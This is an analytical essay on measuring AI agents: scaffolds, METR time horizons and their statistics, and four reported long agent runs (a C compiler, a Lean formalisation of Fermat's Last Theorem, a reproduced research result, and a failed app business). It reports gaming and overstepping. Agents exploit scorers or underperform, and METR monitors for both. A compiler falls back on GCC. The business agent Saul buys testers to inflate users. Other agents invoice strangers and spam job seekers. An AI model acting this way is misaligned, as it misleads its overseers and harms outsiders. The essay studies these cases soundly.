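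Changing the model usually affects the score more than changing the scaffold does. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), success rates varied by 16.8 points across 12 models in one scaffold, and by 4.9 to 7.2 points across scaffolds when the model was held fixed. These comparisons depend heavily on which models are included, because a weak one widens the range. ShellBench's top three models averaged within 1.1 points of each other, but GPT-6 Astra's score varied by 9.9 points between scaffolds. An operator choosing among the best models may gain more from trying a second scaffold than from switching models.

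### Does a large amount of ability remain unused?

These results bear on an older argument about unused ability in AI models. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post by a researcher at the AI company Conjecture, argues that current models could do much more if someone found the right way to use them. When GPT-3 came out, people didn't know most of what it could do, and they discovered its abilities gradually through better prompts, scaffolds and study. Companies now rush to build the next model before they have explored the current one, so unused ability builds up. If that is right, a safety rule triggered by a test that detects a dangerous ability may take effect too late.

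Several replies disagreed. One commenter thought reinforcement learning since GPT-4 had brought out much of the ability that was easy to reach. Another said current models fail on unfamiliar code with complicated logic because their thinking is shallow, which a scaffold can do little to fix. A third noted that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench with just a shell and 74% in a fuller set-up, and that METR's work on scaffolds had improved performance less than waiting six months for a better model.

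Critics also asked for a concrete task that today's models fail but could do with a better scaffold. The post's author replied that failing to think of one proves little, because in three years people will know techniques that nobody can describe now. This is a fair point, but it would hold even if models had no unused ability. One commenter proposed a better test, checking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's models if given the best possible elicitation.

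Liu and Han ran nearly the reverse of that test. They ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code and in the current one, and the number of the 45 hardest problems it solved differed by at most one. They also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold. With the model held fixed, those releases brought no significant gain and nearly doubled token use. So on software repair, recent work on scaffolds has produced little measurable improvement. However, Opus 5 already solved more than three-quarters of the 45 problems, which left limited room for improvement.

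CORE-Bench is the best evidence on the other side. For about a week, the leaderboard's published score for Opus 4.5 was little more than half of what the model could achieve under the same grading. Evaluators can clearly miss a lot of ability. But the scaffold that revealed this ability was already available, so the case shows how much a poor choice among existing scaffolds can lower a score, not that much better scaffolds could be built.

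Many programmers believe that scaffolds matter more than these tests suggest. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critique from April 2026, credited much of the practical progress in coding during 2025 to Claude Code and Codex. It accused METR of understating what AI could do by not testing them, but added a correction after a reader pointed out that METR had tested both. METR's explanation for its result could reconcile the two views. People mostly use these products interactively, and features that help a person steer an agent may add nothing when the agent works alone.

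The case that models have unused ability is stronger for tasks that developers have neglected. One commenter on the overhang post blamed poor elicitation for many of the errors that agents make when running a simulated vending business or using a computer through its screen. The commenter guessed that Claude Code had received at least ten times as much engineering effort as the scaffolds for those projects. Another replied that models may be worse at using a screen than at writing code, in which case improving the scaffold would help less.

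There is also little evidence about very long runs. Most GAIA questions need only a few dozen tool calls, and Vats and Golev stopped every attempt after 15 minutes. Compaction, notes and handoffs can't make much difference in a run that fits inside one context window. In the hidden-judge experiments, where agents had large budgets, handoffs raised their scores.

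## Benchmarks of long tasks and what they show about reliability

If METR puts a model's 50% time horizon at five hours, the model's average success rate on METR's five-hour tasks is about 50%. Its success rate on a single task can be very different, because agents tend to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others of the same length. The time horizon is therefore a better guide to how fast models are improving than to whether a model will finish a particular job, although people often read it as the length of job they can safely hand to an agent.

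### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes a three-second task, picking out the shell script from four file names, and an eight-hour task, rewriting parts of a program for testing trades so that it runs about 30 times faster on a graphics processor.

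METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours rather than the ordinary average of 2.5, so a single slow worker distorts the result less. Failed attempts don't count, although 272 of the 558 human attempts on the longer tasks in the original study failed. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate.

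METR then chooses a scaffold for the agent (the choice made no clear difference in METR's own comparison) and fixes spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. It runs the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger set, with a limit on tokens and time. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. For seven machine-learning tasks rated at eight hours, the pass mark was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

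Some tasks belong to the same family, such as several versions of one data-conversion problem, and an agent that can do one can usually do the others. METR gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of four counts as two tasks. It then fits a logistic curve for each agent:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. Solving for the task length at any other success rate q gives

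$$T_q = h\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR's report on the model, as relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These figures imply a β of about 0.81, which gives GPT-5 a 36% chance of success on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon.

METR counts work as one long task only if people couldn't easily split it up. A thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. By this definition, an agent that spends all night making small, independent fixes has done many short tasks. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

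### Runs that cheat the scoring

A program scores METR's tasks, so an agent can sometimes pass by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the work. METR looks for these runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores.

Even occasional cheating can badly distort a measured horizon. Suppose an agent with GPT-5's curve tricked the scorer in a fifth of the runs it would otherwise have failed, whatever the length of the task. At its true horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, it would pass 60% of the time instead of 50%. Its pass rate would fall to 50% at about 4 hours 16 minutes, so its measured horizon would nearly double. A scorer that mistakenly accepts wrong answers would have the same effect.

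An agent could also deliberately underperform, which would make its measured horizon too short. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes improved monitors for both problems. It also describes an experiment in which some agents pursued a hidden second task alongside the one METR had assigned, while another model reviewed their actions. The monitor's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. When the agent under test is the strongest model available, METR has no stronger model to use as the monitor and must rely more on its human reviewers.

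### What a 50% chance means for one job

To explain what its headline number means, METR describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of these tasks, failed in every run on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

Suppose it succeeds half the time on those mixed tasks. Its average success rate is then 50%, but a retry after a failure succeeds only one time in six, because two-thirds of first failures come from tasks it always fails. With six attempts per task and a perfect verifier, an operator would get about 66% of the tasks done. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, that figure would be 98%.

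This pattern also helps an operator who needs the same job done repeatedly. An agent that has succeeded once on one of these tasks will succeed again five times in six. If an agent must produce a report every night from similar data, a few trial runs are a better guide to its reliability than the published horizon.

GPT-5 is not unusual in this. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's records of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, every run of the same model on the same task had the same outcome. A curve based only on human time, with independent runs, would predict about 60%. (The predicted figure is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model.)

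Switching to another model after a failure may not help much either. In the original study, different models tended to succeed on the same tasks, with a strong correlation of about 0.73 on average. Some of that correlation exists because longer tasks are harder for all models.

### The 80% horizon and the missing 99%

If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon would then be 44 minutes, but METR measured 25 minutes, which is 0.18 times its 50% horizon. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had a 50% horizon of 92 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22.

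The repeated runs suggest why the measured ratio is lower. If an agent had even odds of success on every two-hour task, all six runs would agree on only about 3% of them. GPT-5's runs agreed on about two-thirds. Tasks of the same length evidently vary widely in difficulty, so even at 30 minutes there are some that an agent can't do at all. These tasks pull its success rate below 80% at shorter task lengths than a constant failure rate would.

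Operators usually want a success rate above 80%. The table uses METR's formula to extrapolate from GPT-5's two measured horizons to higher success rates, and compares the results with the horizons a constant failure rate would give, starting from the same 50% horizon.

| Success rate | GPT-5 on METR's curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 44 min |
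| 95% | 3.7 min | 10 min |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 2 min |

The last two rows are extrapolations. METR does not publish a 99% horizon for any model, partly because the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If GPT-5's β were 1 instead of 0.81, its 80% horizon would rise from 25 to 34 minutes, a difference METR could easily miss, but its 99% horizon would nearly triple, to 83 seconds.

The tasks would also have to be very short, and METR says that short tasks are harder to design and to time reliably. In the original suite, tasks under a minute were single steps, such as the question about the shell script, while longer ones were small projects. Success rates dropped abruptly from the single steps to the projects. GPT-5's 99% horizon would fall among the single steps, so it would be weak evidence of how reliably the model completes even a short project.

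Faulty tasks also become a serious problem at this level. If one task in 100 has a broken scorer that rejects every answer, a perfect agent will score 99%. Agents with success rates of 98% and 99% differ by only one expected failure per 100 tasks, so METR would need many more tasks to tell them apart. Repeating the same tasks adds little information because runs of the same task have such similar outcomes. In the GPT-5 example, six runs of one task provide about as much information about the average success rate as 1.4 runs on separate tasks.

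METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend as the ones it can measure. In the original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days. This is decent evidence about how fast horizons at higher success rates grow, but not about how long they are. If an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours had GPT-5's β, its 80% horizon would be about 7.3 hours and its 99% horizon would be under nine minutes.

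The choice of curve matters much less for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's logistic curve and exponential decay to mathematical programming problems. The two methods gave closely matching model rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

### Where measurement stands

By early 2026, METR was describing its older task suite, whose longest tasks take people about 30 hours, as nearly saturated. In May, METR added a measurement of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. It could conclude little more than that the model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, exceeded 16 hours. Estimating the horizon requires many tasks that the agent fails as well as many that it completes. When an agent completes almost everything, the estimate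 depends on a handful of long tasks.

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR published an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in putting the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. At the original study's doubling time of 207 days, measured from 2019 to early 2025, it grows 3.4 times in a year. The new rate also fits the older measurements reasonably well. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and reaching a 40-hour week from there takes about three doublings, or 11 months at the new rate. This check is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

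Progress has also been faster than some close observers expected. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

Part of the growth comes from agents handling their mistakes better. For the original study, METR read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. Twelve of the GPT-4 failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two of o1's. Failures from giving up too early rose from eight to 16. Since o1 completed more tasks, its failures came from harder ones, so the increase doesn't show that it gave up more readily on the same work.

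### How good a measure are human hours?

The newest time horizons depend heavily on estimates of how long people would take to do the tasks. In the original study, METR estimated the human time for 21 of 169 tasks, or 12%. Nguyen and Fithian put the share at 29% for the suite of 228 tasks that followed. In the November suite, most of the human times are estimates, according to Faisal. Timing people on week-long tasks is slow and expensive, and many people fail to finish, so reliance on estimates is likely to grow as tasks get longer.

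In a reanalysis posted on 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined how much errors in the human times matter. METR treats each time as exact. ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty from small numbers of attempts, failed attempts and estimated times:

- The confidence intervals around the horizons widened by 14%.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. A task that defeats half the people who try it is probably longer than the successful times suggest.
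- If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.
- The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so the doubling time doesn't change. In its original study, METR also expressed more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon. An error that varies with task length, however, would distort the doubling time. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest workers, for example, it would underestimate human times for long tasks relative to short ones, and the trend would probably understate the growth in horizons. ErnestScribbler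 couldn't test this without further data from METR.

The people METR times are also new to the project. When METR tried a few repairs from its own codebase, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor five hours would take a maintainer between 17 minutes and one hour. Operators who know a project well should therefore expect an agent to replace much less of their own working time than the horizon suggests.

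Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal increases in human time mean equal increases in difficulty for an agent. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve f, common to all the AI models:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here α is the ability of the AI model. The fitted curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. So a model needed a much smaller improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

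They tested their approach by fitting it to four-fifths of the task families and predicting the results for the rest. Both of their statistical models predicted more accurately than the version of METR's method they used for comparison, on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement was for older AI models, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For some of these, the corrected horizons fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

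The same problem could affect current models, because nobody knows how difficulty changes with task length beyond 30 hours. If tasks of 30 and 120 human hours were about equally hard for agents, one modest improvement would let a model complete both, and METR's chart would show two doublings. If difficulty rose unusually fast in that range, real progress could look like a slowdown.

None of this refutes the exponential trend, which Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge. They also calculated a measure of ability without converting it into hours, and after rescaling, it almost matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of which models are more able, and by how much, even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate. However, Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks represent real work and that the times it records for humans are meaningful.

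METR's standard method gives each AI model its own β. Nguyen and Fithian report that Barry, in a 2026 research note for METR, found that using a single β for all models predicted unseen results better, while giving each model its own flexible curve did not help. With a single β, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the gap between GPT-5's ratio of 0.18 and o3's 0.22 may be noise. In that case, METR's data give little reason to think that newer models are more consistent relative to their horizons. They are reliable on longer tasks because the whole curve has moved. In March 2026, METR also fixed a mistake in the technique it uses to keep fitted curves from becoming too extreme. The mistake had affected earlier measurements.

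Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a poor measure of its difficulty for AI models. METR found that time horizons grew exponentially in several other fields too, but it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In METR's test on understanding videos, the time people needed correlated only weakly with whether models succeeded, so a time horizon for that work would mean little.

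### Tasks that need judgment

Most work is messier than METR's original tasks, which are self-contained and have clear success criteria. METR rated the longer tasks in its original study on 16 factors, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works and whether the agent's resources are limited. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. In later work, METR found that agents scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic test.

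The November update adds tasks whose answers no program can check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations that METR's researchers might use, and METR's staff scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR chose such tasks because they resemble parts of AI research that companies hope to automate.

METR's staff considered none of the agents' designs in the evaluation-design task useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. The summary also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be true if the bar is a minimum standard, since a design can be competent without being worth running. Faisal also reads the result this way, and reports that none of the designs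 was good enough for METR to use.

The rate at which this kind of ability is improving is hard to estimate, because METR has only a few such tasks and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be converted into a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends for work that is hard to check. Reinforcement learning is also harder to apply to such work, because the value of a new research direction may take months to become clear.

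OpenAI found that its models also did worse on jobs its employees gave them than on METR's original tasks. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

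## Reports of single long runs

METR's longest tasks take a person about a week. Operators have also given agents much larger projects, but these cost too much to repeat dozens of times, so the evidence is usually the operator's own account of one run. Four accounts from 2026 are detailed enough to show what the operator supplied besides the goal. Agents wrote a compiler in one, formalised a famous proof in another and reproduced a research result in a third. In the fourth, an agent ran a small business for a day and earned nothing.

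### A C compiler from sixteen agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run, for the C language. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, first drafted the requirements. The agents had to write the compiler from scratch, and it had to be compatible with GCC, a widely used free compiler, and able to compile the core of the Linux operating system. Carlini specified some features of the internal design but didn't explain how to build them. The prompt told each agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, choose the next piece and continue until the result was perfect.

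The scaffold was a Ralph loop running in 16 containers at once. Before starting a task, an agent claimed it by adding a small file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another. No agent coordinated the rest. Over two weeks the loops ran nearly 2,000 sessions, with later sessions continuing the work of earlier ones, and the model use cost just under $20,000. The average session lasted less than three hours, even assuming all 16 agents worked around the clock.

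Carlini put most of the effort into tests and feedback rather than supervising individual steps. This meant finding good test suites, watching for the agents' mistakes and writing new tests to catch them. The agents would spend hours running tests if left alone, so Carlini added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks on every change.

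Carlini's most important intervention came when the agents began compiling Linux. Until then, each agent could pick a different failing test. Compiling Linux was one big task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini wrote a new test that compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting system worked, the agents' compiler had compiled its share correctly. If it failed, some of those files could be recompiled with GCC to find the ones that caused the failure. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

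The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines. It builds a working Linux for three families of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It can't yet replace GCC, because some projects fail to compile and the programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's with all optimisation turned off. The agents also failed to write a usable generator for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. The generated code was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that stage. Carlini describes this as cheating, and a test that only checked whether Linux started would not have detected it.

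Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, reviewed the public code later in February, and Willison (2026) describes the verdict as generally favourable. In the review, published by Modular, Lattner calls the work a "competent textbook implementation", comparable to an early version by a strong undergraduate team. The agents wrote the code from scratch, without internet access, but drew on existing compilers for ideas. Lattner found detailed knowledge of those compilers in the agents' design documents and sees nothing wrong with that, having learned from GCC while building Clang.

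### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language like Lean so that a computer can check every step, including the many that mathematicians leave out. People expected this to take years for Fermat's Last Theorem, but in September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had done it in 11 days.

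The goal was one line of Lean stating the theorem. The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements. Each statement has a "card" that links to the simpler statements its proof relies on. Some agents wrote new cards, others checked that the statements were true as written, and others proved them. Agents starting a new session could see from the graph what remained to be done, so the project's memory did not depend on any agent's context window. Dozens of agents, using an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, produced about six billion output tokens, more than 40 times as many as the compiler project.

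Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day record of the run. People wrote no mathematics beyond the opening line, but they occasionally commented on priorities. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, once told the agents that one construction "sounds high priority". The agents were bad at estimating the remaining work. On the fifth morning, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major theorem would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening.

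Much of the preparation happened before those 11 days. Peng's group at Columbia University had designed Prove2Me, and DAPLab (2026), the lab behind it, credits the platform with making the proof possible. Anthropic's earlier attempts without it had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Those attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof, or roughly 700,000 lines excluding generated boilerplate. The agents also adapted 106 files from two human projects and followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument.

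The platform marked the theorem as proved at 10 p.m. on 17 August. The software tests each card separately and takes the cards below it as given, so the whole proof had not yet been checked. When a person on the team asked that night whether the theorem was now formalised, one agent decided that its reply had to mention the pending recheck. The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and a day later it built them as a single project. Two independent tools then examined the result. One confirmed that the agents had proved the intended statement, and the other, a reimplementation of Lean's core, accepted every step.

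Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why a second checker is useful. The security firm found a bug that made two parts of Lean treat the same piece of text differently. Anyone could use the resulting contradiction to "prove" any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. Proofs that exploit it have to rely on compiled code, and Lean normally records that reliance as an extra axiom. Anthropic's build allowed only Lean's three standard axioms, so it should have rejected such a proof.

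Exact checking also limited the damage from the agents' own mistakes. On the last morning, an agent admitted approving a false lemma, to which another agent had found a counterexample. If nobody had noticed, agents would have wasted time trying to prove the lemma, but Lean would not have accepted it in the finished proof.

Lean does not check whether a proof is readable or reusable. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess the work, Claude reported that about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement from another file. Moving to a newer version of Lean changed 26% of the proof files. The proof also contains no new mathematics. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a mathematician with a five-year grant for the same task thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation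 can now do.

### A research result reproduced in ten days

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent at the software company Salesforce reproduced an earlier result about reinforcement learning, using models of two sizes. Engineers can speed up reinforcement learning by having some machines generate the model's attempts at a task while others update the model, but the attempts then come from an older version of the model and are "stale". The earlier research found that training collapses once the attempts are too stale, and that a mathematical correction prevents the collapse.

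A timer activated the main agent 211 times, about once an hour on the eight days it ran. Each time, the agent read a short file about the state of the project, applied rules it had written in advance, decided what to do next and updated the file. It never read more than 40 lines of any log, and worker agents summarised the rest. Work went to a more capable model only after failing review twice, or when a mistake would be especially serious. The agent used 2,215 of its 3,000 allotted GPU-hours.

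One person checked on the agent once a day. The agent referred 25 matters to this person over the ten days, and the project record also lists nine decisions that only a person could make. The person's answers went into a file that the agent read each time it resumed work, so one reply could guide the rest of the project.

Most of the steering came from other agents. The larger model had to train on a single machine, and after three worker sessions each training step still took 958 seconds and the cause was unknown. The main agent then wrote six ranked hypotheses and gave a worker new directions every half hour. That worker cut the time to 180 seconds in one session. Workers did the hands-on work both times, so the gain suggests frequent direction helped, although the later worker may also have benefited from the earlier failures.

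At both model sizes, training collapsed without the correction and stayed stable with it, as the original researchers had found. The agent set success criteria and a stopping rule before each experiment. A reviewing agent with no memory of the earlier conversation examined the plans and the evidence, and made seven critical findings in 30 reviews. The reviewer also found a way to satisfy the verifier in one planned test without solving the task, and the test was rebuilt before use.

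This check is weaker than Lean's. The agent knew which result it was supposed to find, and it redesigned the environment for its final comparison four times. There were good reasons for this, such as tasks that had become too easy to separate the methods, but each redesign also gave the agent another chance to get the expected result. Nijkamp and colleagues built the scaffold and judged the outcome themselves, and they call the campaign an existence proof rather than a benchmark.

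### A business that earned nothing in a day

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an agent called Saul, which received the prompt "Grow this business as much as possible, now." The business was GutCheck, an iPhone toilet-diary app for people with irritable bowel syndrome. *GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026), an InfoQ China article, reports that the full instruction was longer and harsher. It called the 24-hour run the company's final review. Under its terms, the company would close for good unless revenue and user numbers grew significantly, and unspent money and results after the deadline would not count.

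Saul had unlimited tokens, $350, an email account and full control of a computer. The scaffold regularly sent it the message "continue". The operators had arranged its App Store permissions in advance so that Apple's reviewers wouldn't delay it.

Saul began sensibly by checking the cash, revenue and user numbers, and made several useful changes to the code. It then spent most of the day looking for a way to advertise. Websites blocked it as a bot, and login errors kept it from buying ads from Apple and Meta. It emailed the founder of a patient support group for permission to promote the app there, and the founder agreed. When a test for bots stopped Saul from posting, the founder posted the message for it.

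As the deadline approached, Saul sent bulk emails to people who had tested the app. It also ordered 50 paid testers to raise the user count and structured the order to give them an incentive to buy the product, which meant paying people to become customers. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times and finally made the app free, giving up revenue to attract downloads. Saul also did not notice that its web browser had used up the computer's memory. The computer eventually restarted, but the run lost three hours.

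The business gained five users, from 61 to 66, and no revenue. The increase can't have come from the paid testers, because the 24 hours ended just before the testing company was going to send them the app.

The post's headline gives a loss of $447, but the balance fell by only $99.50, from $350.00 to $250.50, which is exactly the price of the testers. The remaining $347.50 is probably the cost of running the model, since a follow-up, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), calculates its losses by adding model use to the money the agents spent. Saul's prompts came to 320.7 million tokens, which would cost about $1,600 at the list price of $5 per million given by Osmani. Most of each prompt repeats the one before, and developers usually charge much less for repeated text, so a bill of about a fifth of the list price is plausible.

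It is unclear how much of the misconduct came from the instruction and how much from the model. Some readers quoted in the InfoQ article thought that the threat of closure, and money that would become worthless at the deadline, made it rational to buy users. Others replied that Saul could have admitted it couldn't reach the goal. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes OpenAI as finding that the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is more likely than its predecessor to persist beyond what the user intended, although OpenAI says this is rare in absolute terms.

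The follow-up suggests that neither the threat nor this particular model is necessary. Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and 72 hours each, with the prompt "Make as much money as you can, starting now." An agent running Qwen 3.8 reached its limit on outgoing email and began sending invoices to strangers instead, totaling $12,350. One running Grok 4.5 sent unwanted offers to job seekers. Bottleneck Labs halted both agents and cancelled the invoices. Almost every agent spent most of its time asleep, and none earned anything from a customer.

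### What separates the four runs

| Run | What decided success | What the operator had ready | Who else had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Test suites and comparison with GCC | Requirements and tests, with more added during the run | Nobody |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Lean | A platform for dividing up the proof | Nobody |
| Research result | Criteria set before each experiment | A scaffold designed for work lasting days | One person, once a day |
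| Business | User numbers and revenue | A live app, accounts and money | Customers, websites, and advertising and payment companies |

The business, like the other projects, had a precise measure of success. But user numbers can rise without the business improving, and Saul tried to exploit this by buying testers. Lean leaves much less room for such shortcuts. The compiler falls in between, because it got Linux to start by calling GCC for the 16-bit code it couldn't handle itself.

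Feedback also came much faster in the successful projects. An agent that breaks a compiler can run a test, see the error and try again without harming anyone. An agent running a business learns little from an unanswered email about what to change, and it can't take back a message that has annoyed a customer. Critics of the business experiment noted that building a company normally takes weeks or months of trying things and waiting for responses. Even a good human manager might have no results after 24 hours.

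The agents in the three successful runs also rebuilt things that people had already made. GCC exists, Wiles's proof is in print, and the training result had been published, so the agents knew that their goals were achievable. That kind of information raised scores in the hidden-judge experiments. By contrast, nobody knew whether GutCheck could grow in a day, with or without an agent.

None of the three headline figures includes the human work of preparation. The $20,000 for the compiler leaves out Carlini's time, and the 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem leave out the time spent building Prove2Me. Operators can reuse some of this work across projects. For example, Anthropic's researchers used Prove2Me, with three personal subscriptions, to formalise a well-known theorem about prime numbers in three days.

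The business run was much shorter than the others and differed in its measure of success, its feedback and its dependence on outsiders. Four cases are too few to show which difference mattered most, but later business experiments give some hints. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by Andon Labs, which had built a platform for agent-run companies and banned unsolicited messages. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon started five businesses each, and all 15 lost money. Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Better tools and newer models were evidently not enough to make a profit in three days.

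Agents may do better with a business that already has customers. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that monthly revenue grew by 127.7% at one of the three businesses, while at another it was still 3% below its level at purchase. Without similar businesses under human management for comparison, it is hard to know how much of either change the agent caused.

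### From one run to a success rate

One well-checked success is enough to show that something is possible. By February 2026, one had shown that a team of agents could write a C compiler that builds Linux. The report also gives an upper limit on the price, since another operator with the same model, tests and scaffold should be able to repeat the result for about $20,000 if equally lucky.

A single failure proves much less, and some of Saul's obstacles had little to do with the model's ability to run a business. The bank's card-issuing service was broken, and the login for the other payment card had expired. These would probably count as spurious failures under METR's guidelines. Bottleneck Labs admitted that it had not adequately tested the card service.

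The success rate of such runs is much harder to learn, because people rarely publish failures. Publication works like the weak check described earlier, which accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. If one run in ten succeeds, and operators publish every success but only one failure in twenty, then by the same formula 69% of published runs are successes.

Reports do mention failed attempts when a later one succeeded. Anthropic mentioned the failed attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem after a later one had worked. Carlini had given the compiler project to earlier Claude models, and reports that the first ones could barely produce a working compiler and that Opus 4.5's compiler could not compile any large real project. An Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. The model tried 650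 ideas, and none worked. If the employee had stopped there, the attempt would probably not have been reported. Instead, the employee told Claude to try again, and in a second session about 60 helper agents worked for a day and a half and found a new result related to the problem.

Dramatic failures, such as an agent bribing its own customers, also get published because they make good stories. Some readers dismissed the GutCheck experiment as advertising. Dull runs, in which an agent works for three days and delivers something mediocre, are the least likely to be published.

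The best remedy is to choose a set of runs beforehand and report all of them. The second Bottleneck Labs experiment and the Andon Labs test both give results for every agent. Together with Saul, they make 23 short attempts to run a business, none of them profitable. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a true success rate of 12% would produce no successes only about one time in twenty. But the attempts are not independent, because several used the same model and all the agents in each experiment worked under similar conditions, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be higher for agents with more time.

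Nobody has published a comparable series for compilers or large formal proofs. Running ten new teams of agents with Carlini's final tests and requirements would cost about $200,000. Even if all ten succeeded, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above about 74%.

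## Records of agents at work inside companies

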